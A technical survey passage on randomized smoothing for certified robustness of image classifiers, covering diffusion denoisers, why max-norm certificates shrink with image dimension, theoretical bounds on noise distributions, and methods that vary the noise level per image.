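The increase is also far below a factor of seven. If ImageNet networks could tolerate seven times as much noise as CIFAR-10 networks, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 on ImageNet would be like raising it from 0.04 to 0.07 on CIFAR-10, which should reduce accuracy only slightly. In the 2019 results, it reduced accuracy by ten percentage points on ImageNet, about the same as on CIFAR-10. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the Euclidean radius as not increasing on large datasets, which is closer to the evidence than a sevenfold rise or fall but leaves out the moderate gain.

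### Better training and denoisers

One way to keep p high under noise is consistency training, which penalises a network for giving different answers on noisy copies of the same image. In Xia and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 28.4% to 35.0% but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 67.0% to 64.8%.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced adversarial training for smoothed classifiers, which trains the base classifier on noisy images that an attack has also altered. Xia and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10, together with their own method of smoothing two smaller sub-images. At σ = 0.18, adversarial training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 34.5% with noise alone to 45.3%, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 83.4% to 75.5%. Both kinds of training improve certificates at larger radii but somewhat reduce ordinary accuracy.

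Another approach builds the base classifier from an ordinary classifier and a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. The certificate remains valid even if the denoiser makes mistakes. The main advantage, as Hedayatnia and colleagues explain, is that the ordinary classifier can be an existing network trained on clean images.

Since 2023 researchers have often used diffusion models as denoisers. These networks generate pictures by removing noise in many steps, and they are trained on a wide range of noise levels. The model's input at step t should be √a times a clean image plus √(1 − a) times standard Gaussian noise, where a is a known number that depends on t. This equals √a times an image with added noise of variance (1 − a)/a. The certification procedure chooses the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ², with σ expressed on the model's pixel scale. It multiplies each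 noisy copy by √a and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. Running all the remaining steps would take time proportional to t for every copy.

The table shows certified accuracy (%) on ImageNet at each Euclidean radius. ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015, and BEiT is a newer, larger one with 305 million parameters. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters.

| Base classifier and source | σ | n | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
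|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.50 | 100,000 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.00 | 100,000 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| ResNet-50, consistency training (Xia and colleagues) | better of 0.25 and 0.50 | 100,000 | 64.8 | 54.0 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser and ResNet-50 (Xia and colleagues) | better of 0.25 and 0.50 | 100,000 | 66.8 | 46.2 | 31.2 | 24.4 | 0 |
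| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT (Sun and colleagues) | 0.50 | 10,000 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT (Sun and colleagues) | 1.00 | 10,000 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| The same with further training and σ chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 0.50 or 1.00 | 10,000 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The rows with a denoiser suggest that much of the gain on ImageNet comes from the classifier used with it. With a ResNet-50, the denoiser gave 31.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, below the 38.0% that Xia and colleagues obtained from a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. With BEiT, it gave 52.4%. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), BEiT labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. The comparison is imperfect because two research groups ran the tests with different sample counts. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser did help an older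 network, raising Xia and colleagues' certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.4% to 57.8%.

Denoisers also make each copy take longer to process. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify an image with 10,000 copies in their CIFAR-10 tests, about as long as Cohen and colleagues needed for 100,000 copies on an older processor. The smaller sample probably lowers some of the newer results. Certifying a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.50 allows at most three of 10,000 copies to disagree, but about 100 of 100,000. The 34.8% in the table might therefore rise with more sampling.

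The denoising system of Hedayatnia and colleagues, also tested with 10,000 copies, has higher certified accuracy than any row of the table at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Sampling limits the certified radius to 3.20σ, so σ was at least 0.63 for their 40% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 and at least 0.94 for their 29% at radius 3.0.

High accuracy under light noise does not always carry over to large radii. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) compares its mid-sized network with the older consistency training on ImageNet. The new network leads 76.8% to 55.0% without a perturbation, but only 22.6% to 21.0% at the largest radius compared.

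In 2026, Park et al. and Lin et al. worked mainly on reducing the computation needed for certification. Lin et al. report nearly a tenfold speed-up, along with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.

### Resolution, classes and networks

The effect of better base classifiers is the easiest to isolate, because researchers have tested many of them on the same ImageNet classes at similar resolution. Differences in image size therefore cannot explain the rise in certified accuracy since 2019.

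The effect of resolution is harder to separate from that of the number of classes. More classes give the network more ways to be wrong under noise. Many ImageNet classes are also similar, such as breeds of dog, and telling them apart can depend on fine detail that noise hides. This lowers p, so the comparison with CIFAR-10 may understate the benefit of higher resolution. But ImageNet also has far more training images, and Sun and colleagues tested it with a denoiser and classifier several times larger than those for CIFAR-10. These differences raise p and could make the benefit look larger than it is.

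A direct test would be to train the same network on the same ImageNet photographs and classes at 32, 56 and 224 pixels per side, and find the σ at which each version reaches a given certified accuracy. If training found the best classifier at each size, then by the averaging argument σ could grow at least in proportion to the side length. A smaller increase would suggest that training had failed to find the best classifier, since a 224-pixel network could average its input down to 32 pixels first.

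## Why does the certificate against per-pixel attacks shrink with dimension?

At a fixed noise level and top-class probability, the Euclidean radius σΦ⁻¹(p) does not depend on image size. Much research on adversarial attacks instead uses the maximum norm, under which an attacker can change every value of an image by up to a fixed number of brightness levels. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks of 8 and 16 levels out of 255 have received considerable attention in computer vision. At a fixed noise level, the certified radius against these attacks falls with dimension d as 1/√d, and changing the shape of the noise does not prevent this.

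### From a Euclidean radius to a maximum-norm radius

The perturbations with a maximum norm of at most r form a cube around the image. At each corner of the cube, every value has changed by exactly r, up or down, so the corner lies at a Euclidean distance of √(d × r²) = r√d from the centre. A certified Euclidean ball of radius R contains the whole cube only if r√d is at most R. The certified radius in the maximum norm is therefore

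r = R/√d = σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

The divisor √d is 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest Euclidean radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, or 1.91. Dividing by √d gives a certified change of 8.8 brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10, but only 1.25 on ImageNet.

For larger attacks, the last two columns of the table give the smallest σ at which 100,000 unanimous copies could certify each radius.

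| Change per value | Euclidean radius, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean radius, ImageNet | Smallest σ, CIFAR-10 | Smallest σ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1.7 | 12.2 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.5 | 24.3 | 0.91 | 6.4 |

Certifying against changes of 8 levels per pixel on ImageNet would require noise with a standard deviation σ of more than three times the difference between black and white. The smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues already fell to 44% accuracy at σ = 1.00, where the standard deviation equals that difference.

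Smoothing does much better on small images. Blum and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.12 and a form of adversarial training, then divided its Euclidean radii by √d to get per-pixel radii. They certified 62.6% of the test images at 2/255, the highest figure among the seven methods they compared, five of which did not use smoothing. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much larger and newer system and certified 29% of images at a Euclidean radius of 3.0, which the same division converts to just under 2/255 per pixel.

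### The worst case is a brightness detector

For Gaussian noise, no certificate based on p alone can do better than dividing the Euclidean radius by √d, even though most of the Euclidean ball lies outside the cube.

Suppose a base classifier looks only at an image's average brightness and returns the winning class when the average is below some cut-off. Independent Gaussian noise on d values largely cancels in the average, leaving Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√d. An attacker who raises every value by r raises the average by the full r. The problem is therefore one-dimensional, and the smoothed answer changes at exactly r = σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

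On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the noise in the average pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.33 brightness levels. Raising every pixel value by 1.25 levels would be invisible to a person, but it would move the average by 3.8 standard deviations.

This classifier is the worst-case half-space behind Cohen and colleagues' formula, with its boundary perpendicular to a diagonal of the cube. There is one such classifier for each pattern of plus and minus signs over the d values, and an attack that follows the pattern defeats it in the same way. A practical network is unlikely to behave like any of them, but p alone is not enough to rule that out, so the certificate must hold for all of them.

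### Noise of other shapes

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived radii for many distributions in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. The table shows the radii their formulas give at p = 0.99, with each distribution scaled to a standard deviation of 0.5 per value.

| Noise | Radius on CIFAR-10, in levels | Radius on ImageNet, in levels | Decline with d |
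|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.4 | 0.76 | 1/√d |
| Laplace (independent, with heavier tails) | 3.8 | 0.54 | 1/√d |
| Uniform in a Euclidean ball | 3.0 | 0.43 | 1/√d |
| Exponential in the maximum norm | 0.28 | 0.006 | 1/d |
| Uniform in a cube | 0.10 | 0.002 | 1/d |

Noise drawn uniformly from a cube gives the smallest radius in the table, even though the set of attacks it must resist is also a cube. For noise uniform between −λ and λ, the Euclidean limit of about 1.39λ/√d came from shifting every value equally, so the limit in the maximum norm is about 1.39λ/d. A small shift along each axis removes only a thin slice of the cube, but with d axes the slices can add up to a large part of it.

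Exponential noise in the maximum norm has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), and its certified radius is λ ln(1/(2(1 − p))). The formula does not contain d, but for a given λ the noise grows with d. The largest entry of the noise vector is typically about dλ, and the standard deviation of each value is about dλ/√3. Keeping that standard deviation fixed as d grows therefore requires λ to shrink as 1/d, and the radius shrinks with it.

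Yang and colleagues also worked out which shape the noise's contours should have for images where p is barely above 1/2. The same mathematics gives the crystal shape with the least surface energy. Against Euclidean attacks, the best shape is a ball. Against maximum-norm attacks, it is a complicated polytope built from all the sign patterns, but a ball approaches optimal as d grows, while a cube does not. Consistent with this, noise with spherical contours gave higher certified accuracy in the maximum norm than noise with cubical contours in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

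Changing the distribution of the length of spherical noise also seems to matter little on large images. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for the radius for one family of such distributions and showed that it converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as d increases.

### A bound for independent noise

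Comparing individual noise distributions cannot rule out a better, untried one. In 2020 and 2021, four groups proved limits for whole families of noise. Their results cover a range of norms ‖δ‖_q = (Σ|δᵢ|^q)^(1/q), where q = 2 gives the Euclidean norm and increasing q approaches the maximum norm.

Kumar and colleagues considered noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every value, with standard deviation σ. Let b be the probability of the runner-up class. The largest radius that any certificate based on p and b can guarantee is at most

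σ/(2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/q)) × (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√b).

For the maximum norm, 1/q is zero and the bound falls as 1/√d.

The proof uses the brightness detector again and assumes that the noise is symmetric about zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean, the average noise exceeds c with probability at most σ²/(2dc²). The base classifier returns the winning class when the average noise is below c₁, the runner-up when it is above c₂, and a third class in between. The winning class has probability p and the runner-up has probability b, so c₁ is at most σ/√(2d(1 − p)) and c₂ is at most σ/√(2db). By symmetry, raising every input value by (c₁ + c₂)/2 makes these two classes equally likely. The ℓq norm of this attack is d^(1/q) times (c₁ + c₂)/2, which gives the bound.

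With two classes, the bound for the maximum norm is σ/√(2d(1 − p)). At p = 0.99 it is 7.1σ/√d, about three times the Gaussian radius of 2.33σ/√d. At p = 0.99993, the highest value that 100,000 copies can establish, it is 85σ/√d, while the Gaussian radius is 3.81σ/√d. The gap is wide because Chebyshev's inequality also applies to noise that is usually small but occasionally very large. Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter bound for generalised Gaussian distributions, whose density falls as the exponential of a power of |z|. Within this family, Gaussian noise is the best choice up to a constant factor.

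### A bound for any added noise

Kumar and colleagues' argument assumes that the noise is independent across pixels. If the noise in all pixels rose and fell together, it would not cancel in the average, and the brightness detector would be harder to fool. But an attacker could then use a different sign pattern, in which the shared noise does cancel. Blum and colleagues used this observation to prove a theorem that covers any distribution of added noise, including noise that is correlated between pixels.

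Let Δ be the score gap, the difference in probability between the winning class and the runner-up. Suppose that a noise distribution guarantees radius r for every base classifier and every image with a gap above Δ. Then, for q above 2, the noise in at least 99% of the values must have a variance of at least the order of

d^(1 − 2/q) × r²(1 − Δ)/Δ².

For the maximum norm the variance must grow in proportion to d, so the standard deviation must grow as √d. The proof has four steps:

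1. The noise distribution must barely change when an attack shifts it. Take the region of noisy images whose probability changes most under the shift. If the change exceeds Δ, one can construct a base classifier with a gap above Δ at the original image and a tie at the attacked one. So no permitted shift may change the probability of any region by more than Δ.
2. In one dimension, noise that tolerates a shift of length t must be spread out. Cut the line into intervals of length t. The shift carries the contents of each interval into the next, and the probabilities of any two intervals can differ by at most Δ. Intervals far from the centre hold almost no probability, so no interval can hold more than Δ. The noise therefore covers at least 1/Δ intervals and has a typical size of order t/Δ or more when Δ is small.
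3. An image with d values has many independent directions in which this applies. With four values, the sign patterns (+,+,+,+), (+,−,+,−), (+,+,−,−) and (+,−,−,+) are all perpendicular to one another. For any d there are at least d/2 such patterns, if some values may be left unchanged. Each one, scaled to change its values by r, is a permitted attack with a Euclidean length of at least r√(d/2), so the noise must spread out along all of them. Adding the squared noise over these directions gives a total of at least d²r²(1 − Δ)/(800Δ²), or an average variance per value of at least dr²(1 − Δ)/(800Δ²).
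4. The noise could still be concentrated in a few pixels. Remove the value with the largest variance and apply the same argument to the remaining d − 1 values, then repeat. The bound weakens slowly enough to hold for 99% of the values.

Gaussian noise with σ proportional to r√d/Δ meets the requirement, so the theorem's bound grows with d at the right rate. Its constants are too weak for the bound to be a practical limit. For r = 8/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.5, the theorem requires an average σ of about 0.61, while Gaussian noise with two classes needs a σ of 18.

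Blum and colleagues also prove that, for independent noise, there is at least one size s, which may depend on d, such that values above s cannot be too rare. Gaussian noise satisfies this if σ is large enough, as their calculation implies. They therefore overstate their result when they conclude that independent noise must be heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more often than Gaussian noise has.

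### Bounds from geometry

Yang and colleagues allowed the noise distribution to vary from image to image in any way at all. A wider choice of noise needs a condition that excludes useless schemes, since extremely heavy noise would make every smoothed classifier constant and perfectly robust. They called a scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

- A class with probability 1/2 + s at one image has a probability of at least 1/2 at every image within distance r.
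- For any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has class probabilities under noise that differ by at least ℓ.

When s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, r is at most K(s/ℓ)^(1/4)/C, where K is another constant and C depends only on the norm and the dimension. For the maximum norm, C is of order √d, so this limit on the radius again falls as 1/√d.

C is the cotype-2 constant from the geometry of normed spaces. For any list of vectors, we can compare the square root of their summed squared lengths with the average length of their sum when each vector is given a random sign. C is the largest possible ratio of the first quantity to the second. For a list of d vectors that each change a different pixel by 1, the first quantity is √d. Every signed sum changes each pixel by 1, so its maximum norm is 1 and the ratio is √d.

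A smoothing scheme assigns a probability distribution to each image. The first condition requires nearby images to have similar distributions, and the second requires distant images to have different ones, so the assignment must roughly preserve distances. The natural distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any region, and for this distance the ratio never exceeds a fixed constant. Mapping a space with a ratio of √d into one with a constant ratio must distort some distances by a factor of order √d. Since the second condition fixes how far apart the distributions of distant images must be, r has to be small.

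Wu and colleagues extended their Euclidean bound to q-norms with q above 2, for noise that has the same distribution in every direction. The extension only replaces the factor 5/√d with 5/d^(1 − 1/q). For the maximum norm and Gaussian noise, the bound is about 5σ/√d, or 1.6 brightness levels on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The proof uses the same flat cut through a ball of noise as in the Euclidean case, but the cut is now perpendicular to a diagonal of the cube. Unlike the bound of Kumar and colleagues, this one covers some noise whose entries depend on one another, but it does not cover most noise with independent entries.

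### Must the noise stay the same as images grow?

These theorems limit the radius for a given amount of noise, but they do not determine how much noise a network can tolerate. Blum and colleagues argue that the required noise will eventually dominate the useful information, because pixel values have a fixed range while σ must grow as √d. This is true of any single pixel but not necessarily of the whole image, since a network can average neighbouring pixels.

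If an image becomes k times as large along each side with no new detail, it tolerates k times as much noise at the same p, by the averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues. Its Euclidean radius therefore grows by a factor of k. The divisor √d grows by the same factor, so the maximum-norm radius doesn't change.

Blum and colleagues' experiment shows this effect. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and trained the same kind of network at each size. They increased both σ and the size of the attacks used in training in proportion to √d, with σ rising from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24.

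| Side in pixels | d | σ | Ceiling in the maximum norm, 100,000 copies | Ceiling if σ had stayed at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.12 | 2.1/255 | 2.1/255 |
| 48 | 6,912 | 0.18 | 2.1/255 | 1.4/255 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.24 | 2.1/255 | 1.05/255 |

The three curves of certified accuracy against maximum-norm radius were similar. Blum and colleagues present this as support for the relation between r and σ/√d, and the result is consistent with it. But the networks also tolerated twice the noise on images with four times as many values, with little loss of accuracy. Resizing adds no information, so the experiment cannot show what happens on larger photographs that contain more detail.

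Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10 at 8, 16 and 32 pixels per side. Under their formula, doubling the side at a fixed σ and p halves the limit on the maximum-norm radius. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, for example, the limit would be 35/255 at 8 pixels, 17.5/255 at 16 and 8.8/255 at 32. Shrinking an image also removes detail that a classifier may need, so the larger limit at 8 pixels does not guarantee higher certified accuracy.

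The theorem of Yang and colleagues appears to rule out heavier noise on larger images because of its second condition, which they describe as very mild. Two images that differ in a single value, black in one and at full brightness in the other, are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so the condition requires the noise to leave them distinguishable. If σ grows as √d, the noise hides this difference, although the main subject of a large photograph may still be recognisable. The condition therefore limits the noise per pixel more tightly than image classification requires.

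To keep the maximum-norm radius the same, ImageNet networks would have to tolerate seven times as much noise as CIFAR-10 networks. They tolerate only somewhat more, so most of the loss in radius remains on real datasets.

### What the theorems rule out

The limits apply to label-probability certificates that must hold for every base classifier. These certificates use only the probabilities of the leading classes under one noise distribution. Those probabilities cannot rule out the brightness detector, so the certificates must hold for it too. A smoothed ImageNet classifier could resist changes of 8/255 per pixel even when the largest radius provable from p is 1/255, so the theorems do not show that networks are fragile in the maximum norm.

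More sampling does not remove the limit, because the theorems already assume that p is known exactly, as it would be with infinitely many copies. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the exact radius on ImageNet is 0.76 brightness levels, and sampling 100,000 copies already certifies about 0.75. A larger exact radius at the same σ requires a network with a higher p. For a radius of 2/255, the network could misclassify at most about one in 1.7 billion noisy copies, and establishing this at α = 0.001 would take 12 billion copies, all classified the same way. For 8/255, the error rate would have to be about 10⁻¹³⁰.

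Yang and colleagues proved their theorem for two classes and left open whether an equally strong limit applies to many classes. But existing certificates for many classes use only the two leading classes, so the limit applies to those certificates too.

A certificate could escape the limit by using more information about the base classifier. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the limits come from the certificates and not from smoothing itself. They compared the usual certificate with a perfect one, which uses complete knowledge of the base classifier. For uniform noise in a Euclidean ball, they proved that the usual certificate can be the best possible only if p falls when the ball grows slightly. On CIFAR-10, p rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a larger guarantee was possible for each of these.

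Ettedgui and colleagues also proved that a certificate can get as close to the perfect one as desired if it uses class probabilities measured under enough different noise distributions. Their construction covers the space around the image with a fine grid and measures how often the base classifier returns the winning class in each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with d, so the method is impractical for images. The proof still shows that the 1/√d limit does not apply to every certificate for a smoothed classifier.

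To limit computation, some certificates collect only a little information beyond p, such as the gradient of the class probability or information from one additional noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* uses the second option and can certify a Euclidean radius of order √d under certain assumptions. Dividing that radius by √d would leave a maximum-norm radius that does not shrink with dimension. Collecting much more information quickly increases the computation required. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that computes many statistics of the base classifier and runs 100 times slower than certificates based on p alone.

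Assumptions about the classifier can also exclude the worst case. The brightness detector changes its answer abruptly at a cut-off. A network cannot do this if it has a Lipschitz bound, a known limit on how fast its output scores change with the input. Delattre and colleagues note that tight, practical guarantees of this kind remain hard to obtain in high dimensions.

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before adding noise, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most. A simpler method is to average a 224×224 image down to 32×32. If each original value changes by at most r, each averaged value also changes by at most r, so the Euclidean length of the change is at most r√3,072 after averaging, compared with r√150,528 before. With noise added to the small image, the certified Euclidean radius is divided by 55 instead of 388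 to get the per-pixel radius, but the classifier can no longer use the detail that averaging removed.

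## Why can the noise level not be tuned freely to each image?

Every certificate described so far uses one noise level σ for all images. This forces a compromise, because a small σ limits the radius and a large σ lowers accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues measured this loss on CIFAR-10, using the method of Cohen and colleagues. As σ increased from 0.12 to 1.00, abstentions rose from 4% to 29% and wrong answers from 15% to 24%. The loss also differs between classes. In an earlier experiment they describe, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22% over the same range, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.00.

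The usual formula for the radius is not valid for a classifier that chooses σ separately for each image. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) used this formula after adjusting σ by gradient ascent until the estimated radius at the image stopped growing or the steps ran out. Choosing σ for each image could give larger radii than a fixed σ, since Sun and colleagues found that the σ giving the largest radius varies widely among CIFAR-10 test images.

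### Where the standard proof fails

The proof compares noisy copies of an image x with noisy copies of a neighbour x′, and it assumes the same σ for both. If the system chooses σ separately for each image, x′ may receive a different noise level.

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 within distance 1 of the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At a point 50 units from the origin, a search for the largest radius keeps increasing σ. At σ = 20, for instance, class 0 has a probability of about 0.99995 and the formula gives a radius of 77, which includes the origin. If σ were also 20 at the origin, the smoothed classifier would return class 0 there. But at the origin, a search starting from σ = 0.25 decreases σ, and the smoothed classifier returns class 1, so the certificate is false.

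The worst-case base classifier also changes. With noise level σ at x and σ′ at x′, the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at a point z is

(σ/σ′)^d × exp(‖z − x‖²/(2σ²) − ‖z − x′‖²/(2σ′²)).

When σ = σ′, the squared terms in z cancel and the ratio depends only on z's position along the line from x to x′, so the ordinary proof needs only one coordinate. When the noise levels differ, the squared terms remain, and all d coordinates carry information about which noise level produced z. The worst-case base classifier then has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one.

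### Telling two noise levels apart

The squared length of Gaussian noise, ‖ε‖², averages dσ². Its standard deviation is σ²√(2d), so its relative spread is √(2/d). This is 2.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.36% on ImageNet. Nearly all the noisy copies of an ImageNet image therefore lie in a thin shell around the original.

Suppose an ImageNet image x has σ = 0.50 and an almost identical neighbour has σ = 0.495. The variances differ by 2%, which is more than five times the relative spread. A base classifier could measure the distance from x to each noisy copy and return the winning class only when that distance is above a cut-off halfway between the two shells. It would return that class on about 99.7% of the copies at σ = 0.50 but only 0.3% at σ = 0.495, so the smoothed classifier would give the two images different answers.

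As with the brightness detector, p alone cannot rule out such a classifier. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result for noise whose entries are drawn independently from any one distribution with a finite fourth moment. If two nearby images have different fixed noise levels, the worst-case probability of the winning class at the second image is at most C/d, where C does not depend on d. They concluded that σ must be almost constant throughout the region a certificate covers.

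### How slowly the noise level must vary

Súkeník and colleagues worked out how much σ can vary for Gaussian noise. Suppose that σ′ is smaller than σ and that x′ practically coincides with x:

1. Take a ball around x with squared radius dσ′². Slightly more than half of the noise at level σ′ falls inside it.
2. At the larger level σ, the share of noise inside the ball is at most exp((d/2)(ln u + 1 − u)), where u = σ′²/σ². This is a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of rare outcomes.
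3. If that share is below 1 − p, a base classifier can return another class everywhere in the ball and still give the winning class a probability of p at x. At x′, the other class then receives more than half of the votes.

No certificate based on p can therefore cover x′ if

ln u + 1 − u < 2 ln(1 − p)/d.

When σ′ is close to σ, this condition is roughly σ′/σ < 1 − √(ln(1/(1 − p))/d), so the permitted change shrinks as 1/√d. A similar limit applies when σ′ is larger than σ. The table gives the smallest ratio σ′/σ that the theorem allows.

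| Dataset | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, d = 784) | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels (d = 196,608) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the ImageNet limits are lower by only about 0.001. More sampling does not relax them.

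Even these limits are optimistic, because they apply at distance zero and the permitted change in σ shrinks as x′ moves away from x. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, a constant σ of 0.5 gives a radius of 1.55. If σ varies, even a radius of 1 would require every image within that distance to have a σ of at least 0.477.

Súkeník and colleagues considered photographs of the same kind at increasing resolution. Typical Euclidean distances between the images grow as √d, as do the radii and noise levels needed for comparable protection. The permitted relative change in σ per unit of distance falls as 1/d, so the total relative difference in σ between two typical images shrinks as 1/√d, even though the images are further apart.

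### A certificate for slowly varying noise

A valid certificate is possible if ln σ(x) changes by at most r per unit of distance. If the noise level at x is σ, the noise level at distance R from x must lie between σe^(−rR) and σe^(rR). Súkeník and colleagues proved that only these two extremes need checking at each distance. The certified radius is the largest R at which the winning class keeps more than half of the votes in both worst cases. This radius is never larger than the ordinary radius for the same p and σ, so any gain must come from giving some images a better σ.

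They set σ(x) from the average distance between x and its 20 nearest training images, giving isolated images more noise on the idea that these tend to lie further from a change of class. On CIFAR-10, with r = 0.01 and base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, this gave higher certified accuracy than constant noise at the base level, mainly by softening the sudden drop at the largest certifiable radius. At a base level of 0.50, the results were generally worse. Accuracy without a perturbation did not change significantly.

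The rule also raised the average noise level by about 5%, for example from 0.12 to 0.126. When Súkeník and colleagues compared the rule with constant noise at the higher level, its advantage in certified accuracy disappeared. The gain therefore seems to have come from using more noise, not from adapting it to each image. On ImageNet, numerical instability prevented them from computing the certificate.

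### Keeping σ constant inside the certified region

Another approach lets σ change between regions but keeps it constant within each one. Alfarra and colleagues recognised that their original classifier lacked a valid certificate, so they added a memory of earlier images and their certified regions. A new image inside a stored region gets that region's class, and the system shrinks any new region that would overlap one with a different class. They found no such overlaps in their experiments.

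Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers now depend on the order in which images arrive, and that two devices with different memories can disagree. They also argue that a lack of conflicts is weak evidence that the radii are correct. The CIFAR-10 test images are so far apart that one could assign each a radius of 4 or 5 without any calculation and probably never see a conflict.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) avoids the memory by running several smoothed classifiers, each with its own fixed σ. The system starts with the largest σ and moves to the next smaller one until p exceeds a threshold, then accepts that classifier's answer. With a threshold of 1/2, the final radius is the smallest of several ordinary radii. One protects the accepted answer, and the others ensure that no classifier with a larger σ starts returning a different class. However, the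 largest σ that passes may not give the largest radius. An image with p = 0.51 at σ = 1.00 gets a radius of 0.025, even if σ = 0.25 would have given it 0.9.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues instead train a second network to choose σ. (Xia and colleagues' 2024 method of nearly the same name is unrelated and smooths two smaller sub-images.) Sun and colleagues prove that if σ(x) is constant within distance R_σ of an image x, and the ordinary certificate at that σ gives a radius R_c, then the answer cannot change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. This holds because every image within that distance receives the same noise level, so the system behaves there exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier.

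To certify that σ is constant, they treat the choice of σ as another classification problem:

1. The second network, the variance estimator, assigns an image to one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00.
2. The system smooths this network too, always with the same noise level of 1.00. The most common choice becomes σ(x), and the ordinary formula gives R_σ.
3. The system then smooths the image classifier with noise at level σ(x), which gives the class and R_c.

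Suppose the estimator chooses a noise level of 0.50 on 90% of its noisy copies, which gives R_σ = 1.28, and the classifier then has p = 0.99, which gives R_c = 1.16. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 1.16. If the estimator had chosen 0.50 on only 60% of the copies, R_σ and the final radius would both have been 0.25.

Each radius comes from a finite sample and can be too large. If the failure probabilities are α for the class and β for the noise level, the chance that at least one radius is wrong is at most α + β, even if the two errors are related. Sun and colleagues set both to 0.0005, which keeps the total at the usual 0.001. With 100,000 copies, σ = 1.00 and 80% of the votes, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces R_c only from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

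This method avoids the dimensional obstacle by keeping the noise level constant within each certified region. A certificate based on p still cannot cover two noticeably different noise levels in a high-dimensional space. The noise level can jump from 0.25 to 1.00 at a border between regions, but an image close to the border gets a small radius. Neither R_σ nor R_c contains d explicitly, so varying σ this way does not become harder merely because the image has more values.

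### Costs and results

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies per stage took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Jeong and Shin's cascade took 20.2 seconds on average, but up to 42.2 seconds for images that needed all three noise levels.

Preparing and training the estimator takes much more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. To create the training labels, Sun and colleagues estimated the radius of every training image at every candidate σ, using 100 noisy copies each time. This took about 5,400 processor-hours on ImageNet, and training the estimator took another 500. The whole pipeline took about 20 processor-hours on CIFAR-10.

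The table shows certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at each radius, from Sun and colleagues' tests.

| Method | σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant noise | 0.50 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Constant noise | 1.00 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Variance estimator, same classifier | chosen per image | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
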